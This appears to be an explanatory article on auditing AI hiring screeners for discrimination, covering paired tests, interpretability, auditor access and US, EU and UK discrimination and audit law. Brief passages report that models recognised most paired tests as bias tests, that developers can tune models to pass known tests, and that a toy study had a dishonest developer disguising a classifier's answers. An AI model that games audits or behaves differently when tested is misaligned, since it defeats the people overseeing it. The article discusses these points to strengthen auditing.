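# Interpretability methods in algorithmic auditing and the legal standards such audits must meet

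## What a discrimination audit is and what it means to look inside a model

An algorithmic audit evaluates an automated decision system against a stated set of criteria. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and firms that do this work, includes in its definition that the findings may be reported to the audited company, the public or a regulator, or used as evidence in court. A discrimination audit examines whether a system disadvantages groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. Auditors have traditionally examined only a system's decisions. Some now also examine the numbers a model computes to reach a decision, but lawyers and researchers disagree about what this can prove.

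Suppose an employer receives several thousand applications for a sales job and screens the résumés with a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. The model reads each résumé alongside the job advertisement and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone call. The employer rents the model from a vendor, and its recruiters read only the résumés that got a "yes".

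### Who commissions audits and who carries them out

The vendor that develops the screener may want an audit to find faults before a customer does. The employer that deploys it may need one to comply with the law. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Regulators and rejected applicants come to audits as adversaries of the vendor or employer. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 civil actions in the United States over allegedly discriminatory algorithms. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that recruiting software at a company called iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case settled. In another, job applicants sued Workday, which sells screening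 software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The practical obstacles that Chien and colleagues identify from such cases include barriers to information about the algorithm and missing records of the affected people's race or sex.

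Audits also differ in who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff examine its system. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts one such review, which found that an experimental Amazon hiring tool discriminated against women. The tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it after the review. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company. ProPublica's journalists conducted one when they showed that a risk score for criminal defendants falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than White ones.

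People use these labels inconsistently. pymetrics, a company that screens candidates for employers, opened its code in 2020 to a team of academic computer scientists. According to Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, the team checked, among other things, whether demographic data had leaked into the training of the company's models and whether the company's own fairness test worked as described. It passed the company with stated qualifications. pymetrics then advertised a "third-party audit". Other researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) instead defines a "third party" as an ostensibly independent firm hired to do the audit, and says that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026)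 observes that audited companies pay for most of what is now called third-party algorithmic auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of European rules, also adopts the stricter sense, in which the auditor has no contract with the audited company. This sense is more useful because the label then gives readers some information about who paid.

### The paired test, from housing to software

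Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the standard tool of a discrimination audit to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person audits, in which people posed as home-seekers and compared how agents treated them. This method is weak because two testers never differ only in race, and testers who know the purpose of the study may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. By then, British researchers had already begun to send written applications instead.

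For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They took real résumés from job sites, removed the names, changed the schools and employers, and sorted the results into higher and lower quality. They chose distinctively White and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then surveyed people in public places in Chicago to check that they associated the names with the expected race. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements, typically with four résumés each, two of each quality, and randomly chose which résumé in each quality group got the Black-sounding name, so the same résumé went to some employers under a White-sounding name and to others under a Black-sounding one.

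Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with Black-sounding names. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the gain from eight more years of work experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 points for White-sounding names and by 0.51 points for Black-sounding names, though the second gain was not statistically significant.

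Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged their study's limits. It measured callbacks, not job offers, some employers may not have noticed a name or inferred race from it, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone of their race. Vecchione and colleagues emphasize the first limit, calling the result a "thin slice" of hiring. In one review of more than 100 such studies, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback.

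A paired test submits applications that are identical except for a cue to a protected attribute, and compares the decisions. The method suits software well because a tester can send a language model the same résumé thousands of times without wasting anyone's time. Kun credits Sandvig and colleagues with proposing in 2014 that researchers audit algorithms in the spirit of the matched-tester studies, using methods that ranged from reading the code to simulating users.

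Gao and colleagues did this with fourteen models and about 6,000 real job postings. Each posting had four pairs of applicants, which makes 24,024 pairs per model. Most pairs are uninformative because both applicants get the same answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs. Only the White-named applicant got the "yes" in 953 of these, and only the Black-named applicant did in the other 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

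Audits with other designs have found different results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, varied several gender cues at once on 2,484 résumés and asked five models, each in two assigned recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. But the male versions also had phrases like "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". In a test on 300 résumés with the same phrases in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, and in one of four in the senior role. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only names and tested five recent models in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically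 significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first changed an applicant's rank about as much as any demographic effect they measured. When shown an obvious paired test and asked its purpose, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, without being prompted towards that answer.

These results largely don't contradict one another, because they measure different models, cues and questions. For the employer in the example, a test that found no discrimination using someone else's prompt offers little reassurance. The relevant test uses the vendor's current model, the employer's own instructions and the format in which the screener works.

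### Layers, activations and interpretability

The discussion so far has treated the screener as a machine that takes in text and outputs "yes" or "no". Inside, the model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, then recalculates those lists in rounds called layers. Each layer combines the lists with weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes new lists to the next layer. Layers also mix information across the text, so the numbers for the word "captain" come to reflect the "women's chess club" earlier in the line. The last of dozens of layers produces a probability for each possible next word, and the answer comes from those probabilities.

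The intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every applicant, they change with each résumé. When people talk about looking inside a model, they mostly mean looking at its activations.

No programmer wrote a rule for whom to phone. Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Interpretability is the research that tries to work these mechanisms out. For Sharkey and colleagues, someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to change it as intended.

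Researchers look inside a model in two main ways. One is to divide the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. This is hard, partly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and partly because the mechanism may be one that no person would think of. For example, one small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face did it with Fourier transforms. The other way is to start from a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it. A discrimination auditor will usually prefer this second approach, because the relevant concepts, such as race, sex and age, are already set out in law. Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that the field still needed considerable progress to reach most of its goals.

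### What an auditor can reach

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can submit their own inputs and study the outputs, which is enough for every paired test described above. White-box access lets the auditor see and alter the weights and activations, or train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. For example, an auditor might see the probability behind each answer, and so notice that Greg scored 0.81 and Emily 0.74 although both got a "yes". "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper also describes a compromise for vendors worried about theft, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model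 but cannot copy it.

How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the purpose of the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, then trained other networks to estimate how far each classifier's average prediction differed between two groups. Giving these auditing networks access to the classifiers' hidden layers cut the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using larger auditing networks cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries available. Hidden layers add little here almost by definition, because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain it.

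The result was different when the developer was dishonest and secretly reported the classifier's answer to a different input. A detector that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, but it improved as it gained access to the raw score and hidden layers. Toy classifiers with five inputs are much simpler than a language model reading résumés, but the logic of the first result should still apply.

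### Encoding, use and disparity

Much confusion about bias inside models comes from running together three findings that need separate evidence.

- **Encoding** means that someone can read the attribute from the model's activations: a simple classifier, given the numbers the screener computes over Emily's résumé, reports that the applicant is a woman.
- **Use** means that the attribute changes the model's decisions: the screener says "yes" to Greg and "no" to Emily on the same résumé.
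- **Disparity** means that the decisions differ between groups: 25% of the men who apply get a "yes" and 18% of the women.

A model that has learned English can hardly avoid encoding sex, since it must predict whether a sentence about Emily continues with "he" or "she". This encoding does not by itself show that the screener gives her a lower score for being a woman. Women can also score lower overall when the screener does not use sex at all. If it rewards unbroken employment and more women than men in the pool have taken career breaks, women will fall behind even though swapping the name on any résumé changes nothing. Conversely, a screener that penalises women can still produce equal totals for men and women if the women in the pool are better qualified.

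A paired test gives evidence of use, and comparing the shares of men and women who get a "yes" gives evidence of disparity. Neither requires looking inside the model. But a paired test detects use only of the cue it varies. A test that swapped first names might well have missed the fault in Amazon's model, which penalized the word "women's". Internal methods could avoid this limit. An auditor who can find where a model represents sex can change that representation directly and see whether the decision changes, whichever words on the résumé revealed the applicant's sex.

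US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The nearest terms in the EU and the UK are direct and indirect discrimination, respectively. Equating use with disparate treatment and disparity with disparate impact oversimplifies the law, and Chien and colleagues warn that technical papers often do roughly this. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains that a disparate impact must be both unjustified and avoidable, and measuring the gap alone cannot establish either.

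There are three views on what a discrimination audit should examine. Some hold that testing outcomes is enough, because discrimination law concerns what happens to people and an auditor can measure that from a model's decisions. Others, including Casper and colleagues, hold that auditors must look inside the model, because output tests can miss faults and a developer who knows the tests can tune a model to pass them. A third group holds that courts and regulators cannot yet base findings on internal evidence, because the methods are still too unreliable and it takes too much inference to get from a signal in the activations to an unlawful act.

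## What discrimination law requires a claimant to prove

Whether an auditor needs to look inside a model depends partly on what a court requires a claimant to prove. The main US statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A rejected applicant can use it to claim either disparate treatment or disparate impact. The federal government stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in 2025, and in 2026 its lawyers declared the EEOC's version of the doctrine unconstitutional. But Congress has not repealed disparate-impact liability, and private claimants can still sue under it.

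### Disparate treatment

Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire a person "because of" a protected attribute. The Supreme Court reads this phrase as a test of but-for cause, meaning that the decision would have been different if, for example, the applicant had been of another sex and everything else had stayed the same. An auditor who runs a paired test checks much the same thing in a model. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court added that a decision can have several but-for causes. If an employer doesn't call a woman who has a weak reference, but would have called a man with the same reference, it can't defend itself by pointing to the reference.

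In 1991, Congress made Title VII violations easier to prove. A claimant now has to show that the protected attribute was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also influenced the employer. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still declare a violation and order the employer to stop discriminating, but it can't award damages or order the employer to give the claimant the job. Age claims, which fall under a separate statute, still require but-for cause.

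The Court also describes disparate treatment as requiring a discriminatory intent or motive, a requirement that is hard to apply to software. Intent here doesn't mean ill will, however. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public utility made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true and the utility bore women no hostility, but the Court still found a violation because each woman paid more than she would have as a man. An employer who knows that its screening software marks women down, and keeps using it, seems to be in much the same position as that utility. An employer who doesn't know is a harder case, because no person decided to treat women differently.

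Employers rarely announce a discriminatory reason, so courts often use a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant must first show that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her and that it kept looking for someone else. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and she must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the same standard applies to members of majority and minority groups. In tests by Gao and colleagues, some recent models favoured Black-sounding names. Screening applicants with such a model therefore exposes an employer to the same kind of claim as using one that favours White-sounding names.

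### The three steps of disparate impact

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and both excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than White ones. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, holding that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

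*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate-impact claims harder to bring. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers on the cannery lines were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough to establish disparate impact, and that claimants must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity. It also required claimants to persuade the court that the practice lacked a business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress removed that burden from claimants, kept the requirement to identify a specific practice, and codified the doctrine as a three-step test at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k).

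1. The claimant demonstrates that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

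The practice is easier to identify with an automated screener than it was in the cannery case, because every applicant passes through the same program. A claimant who challenges one element of the process, such as a penalty for career breaks, must normally show the effect of that element. The statute makes an exception, which could matter a great deal for language models, if she proves that the elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then treat the whole process as one practice.

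An employer also cannot defend a biased screening stage by offsetting its effect later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White ones. The Court still allowed the Black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had denied them a chance to compete.

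At the second step, employers have traditionally relied on validation, evidence that a selection procedure measures something the job needs. Four federal agencies set out the accepted methods in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. For a résumé screener, the most natural method would be to compare its scores with the later sales of the people hired. An employer can also show that a test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait important to the job. A vendor's assurance that its model finds strong candidates isn't validation under any of these methods.

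### How large a disparity has to be

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity a claimant must show at the first step. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision) as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

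Suppose the screener accepts 40% of men and 28% of women. The ratio is 28/40, or 0.70, so the screener fails the four-fifths rule. If it instead accepts 90% of men and 78% of women, the gap is still 12 percentage points, but the ratio is 78/90, or 0.87, and the screener passes. The second case looks worse than the first if an auditor compares only rejection rates. The screener rejects women 1.2 times as often as men in the first case (72% against 60%) and 2.2 times as often in the second (22% against 10%).

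The ratio also takes no account of the number of applicants. A significance test does, by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the screener selected both groups at the same underlying rate. A common version divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The Supreme Court suggested a similar threshold in 1977, in cases about the selection of grand jurors and teachers, treating a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" as a reason to doubt that chance explained it.

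| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z with 100 of each | z with 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 0.70 | 1.79 | 5.66 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 | 2.31 | 7.32 |

With 100 men and 100 women, the two tests contradict each other in both rows. The screener that fails the four-fifths rule shows no statistically significant gap, while the one that passes shows a significant gap. With 1,000 of each, both gaps are far too large to attribute to chance. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 2.0, though few people would call a one-point gap a serious barrier.

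The Guidelines let agencies find adverse impact even when the ratio of selection rates is above four-fifths, if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Agencies can also disregard a ratio below four-fifths when the numbers are small and the difference is not significant. Courts have never had to follow the four-fifths rule, and a plurality of the Supreme Court said in 1988 that it had given them no more than "a rule of thumb". An audit that reports only a ratio, whether 0.83 or 0.75, therefore does not show whether the employer broke the law. In either case, the employer might have to justify the practice and might succeed in doing so.

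### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies but can't amend a statute, so a rejected applicant can still hire a private lawyer and sue under the statute.

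The changes for lenders go further, because they alter a regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex and age, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had endorsed an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The Bureau's rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, replaced that endorsement with a statement that the Act provides for no such test. Under the new official comment, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's law firm guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement*, neutral criteria break the rule only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute. Under that comment, a lender whose model uses postcode as a stand-in for race has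 not discriminated unless someone intended the model to favour or disadvantage people because of their race.

The Bureau has a respectable textual argument. When the Supreme Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it relied on words in the Fair Housing Act that refer to the effects of an action. Title VII has comparable words, but the credit statute says only that creditors may not discriminate "on the basis of" the listed attributes. NCLC counters with a Senate report showing that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, and adds that Congress amended the credit statute over nearly fifty years without changing the effects test.

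Courts will have to settle the point themselves, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they owe no deference to an agency's reading of a statute. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers note that private plaintiffs can argue that the Act still covers disparate impact. But those plaintiffs may face another obstacle, because the Act protects creditors who follow a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the new rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a separate suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

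For employers, the central document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion the Office of Legal Counsel addressed to the chair of the EEOC on 9 June 2026. The Office, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone, and it proposed three corrections.

The first correction concerns business necessity. The Office would require an employer to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. It objected to the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines, which by its count contain between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each type of study. The second correction would require claimants to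 show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices. Under the third, a claimant's alternative would have to serve the employer equally well, including in cost, and she would lose if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. An employer could probably defend most résumé screeners under this version of the law without a validation study.

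The Office starts from the claim, taken from Heriot's *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), that almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. It argues that if employers must justify every disparity at great expense, they will adjust their decisions by race to avoid having any. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters, on which White candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. It presents *Griggs* as such a case, noting that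 Duke Power's jobs were segregated by race and that the company introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a reply in November. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the statute has never required racial proportionality, and that the Office offered no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. *Ricci* does show that one employer felt such pressure, but also that the law already punishes employers who give in to it too readily.

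The corrections fit the statute poorly. In 1991 Congress stated that it was codifying business necessity as the Supreme Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*, but the Office takes its generous version largely from *Inclusive Communities*, a later case about a different statute. Congress also tied the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for its requirement that an alternative be equally effective, though that phrase goes back to a 1988 plurality opinion. A strict version of the causation rule on outside factors would make *Griggs* itself hard to win, because the disparity in that case owed much to segregated schools, which Duke Power had not created.

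None of this binds a court, and Kim and Johnson stress that the Office's opinions carry no special weight outside the executive branch. Lawyers and economists interviewed by Bloomberg Government said the opinion can't protect employers from private suits or state enforcement. But the opinion does govern what the EEOC will do. In July the agency rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action, and in October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

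The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines next, including the four-fifths rule. The agency's timetable, given in National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), projected a final rescission in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescission may hurt employers as much as claimants. The statute would still require employers to justify a disparity, but they would lose the official guidance on how to do so.

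### What remains enforceable in the United States

Private suits are the largest category of claims that survives. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before she sues under Title VII, but she can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. The class action against Workday is one such suit. Age claims are also unaffected by the dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded them because age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution. However, two federal appeals courts have held that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims by existing employees but not by outside applicants.

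Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows such claims, and that ruling would stand even if the federal housing department repeals its disparate-impact regulation, as it proposed in January 2026. But the Court also required "robust causality" between a policy and a disparity, and said that defendants must have room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card has no similar federal claim and may need to rely on state law.

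Many states have such laws. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general respond to the federal campaign by arguing that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute that Congress passed. They describe disparate impact as a long-standing and constitutional tool, and encourage organisations to collect data to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, but the officials who issued it, including those of California, New York and Illinois, can bring cases. On the day the Bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Maryland added a discriminatory-effects provision to its fair housing law in May.

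An employer that hires in several states therefore can't safely stop measuring disparities. Some employers seem tempted to stop. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years. The lawyers at National Law Review advise companies to keep auditing, but through counsel so that attorney-client privilege protects the analysis. If companies follow that advice, regulators and applicants may never see many of the audits.

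The Supreme Court may soon say more about how disparity relates to intent. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to the admissions policy of four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents allege that the county designed a race-neutral policy to reduce the share of Asian American students (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The lower courts dismissed the case because those students were still not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. The question, quoted in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* (Somin, 2026), is whether claimants must show that the targeted group suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of applicants. This is a constitutional case about intent and won't decide whether Title VII's disparate-impact provision is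 valid, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that it could affect how the doctrine works in employment. If the parents win, equal or better group totals would become a weaker defence for a public body accused of deliberate discrimination.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law also distinguishes between two similar kinds of discrimination, which it calls direct and indirect. EU directives cover race (2000/43), sex at work (2006/54), and religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work (2000/78), and member states implement them in national law. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put a group at a particular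 disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses nearly the same definitions, but its test for justification is whether the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Employers can generally justify only indirect discrimination, although both systems also let them justify direct discrimination by age.

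Motive matters less in Britain than in the United States. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James, at 61, got in free and Mr James, also 61, paid 75 pence. The House of Lords found direct discrimination because he would have got in free but for his sex. The council's aim of helping pensioners made no difference. A proxy that matches a protected attribute exactly, as pension age did, therefore counts as the attribute itself.

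Using a looser proxy can be either direct or indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice told the national court to treat this as direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and otherwise to consider whether it was indirect. The Court also held that the law protected the complainant, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage.

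Neither system has a four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in Britain met a condition for bringing unfair dismissal claims, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look considerable at first sight, but said a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords held the gap was large enough, then found the condition justified.

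The shift in the burden of proof helps a European claimant most. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *McDonnell Douglas* cases, by contrast, an American employer only has to state a reason, and the claimant must still persuade the court. A European employer also has to show that its practice was necessary, which is difficult if a less harmful one would have worked as well. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that such an alternative exists.

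An employer's secrecy can count against it in a discrimination claim. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company could not tell how its pay system arrived at their wages. The Court of Justice held that, once the women showed that female employees earned less on average than men across a fairly large number of employees, the company had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected engineer wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could take the company's refusal into account.

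The burden of proof shifts only if the claimant first proves facts that call for an explanation, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021). Mr Efobi, a Black African postman, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within the company. He had no evidence about the people who got them, and his claim failed.

A claimant does not have to explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority candidates passed a civil service test at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The employer could still defend itself by justifying the test, or by showing that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not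 turning up. On that reasoning, an applicant in Britain who challenges a screening model does not have to explain how it produces the disadvantage before the employer has to justify using it.

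## What compliance rules require of an audit

Compliance rules set out what companies that build or use automated decision systems must test, record or disclose, even if no one has sued. Few of these rules require a test for discrimination, and none of the main American or European ones requires a company to examine its model's activations. Duties to explain individual decisions come closest to requiring this, because a company needs some evidence of what drove a decision to explain it truthfully.

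No federal statute requires American employers to audit hiring software, and agencies have withdrawn some of their advice on auditing it. In 2023 the EEOC published a document that applied the four-fifths rule to algorithmic tools and warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's product. The agency removed it from its website in January 2025. That May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers to keep records of the impact of their selection procedures. Employers who want concrete instructions now have to look mostly to cities and states.

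### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the employer must also post the results publicly and notify candidates, or face civil penalties. The penalties start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeat violations.

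For a tool that answers "yes" or "no", the city's rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio, the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The combined figures can show a disparity that doesn't appear in the separate ones. Suppose 1,000 White men, 1,000 White women, 1,000 Black men and 1,000 Black women apply, and the screener accepts 27% of the Black women and 36% of everyone else. The ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 31.5/36, or 0.875, and so is the ratio of Black applicants' rate to White applicants'. But the ratio for Black women is 27/36, or 0.75. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

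For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1.0, even when men hold 90 of the top 100 places and the employer interviews only those 100.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though that ratio would be useful evidence for anyone suing it for disparate impact. The audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender, not by age or disability. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, uses the term "disparate impact audit."

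The auditor needs only a table of past decisions with each applicant's race and sex, not the black-box access to the model that a paired test requires. The audit therefore measures disparity, but can't show whether the screener uses an applicant's sex. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on data from other employers that have, so a vendor can commission one audit for many customers. Those results would be weak evidence of how the screener treats applicants for this employer's sales job.

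The auditor must be able to exercise "objective and impartial judgment". Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool is disqualified, as is anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit or has a financial interest in either company. But the employer or vendor can pay the auditor's fee. Some researchers, who use stricter terms, would call an audit paid for this way a second-party audit.

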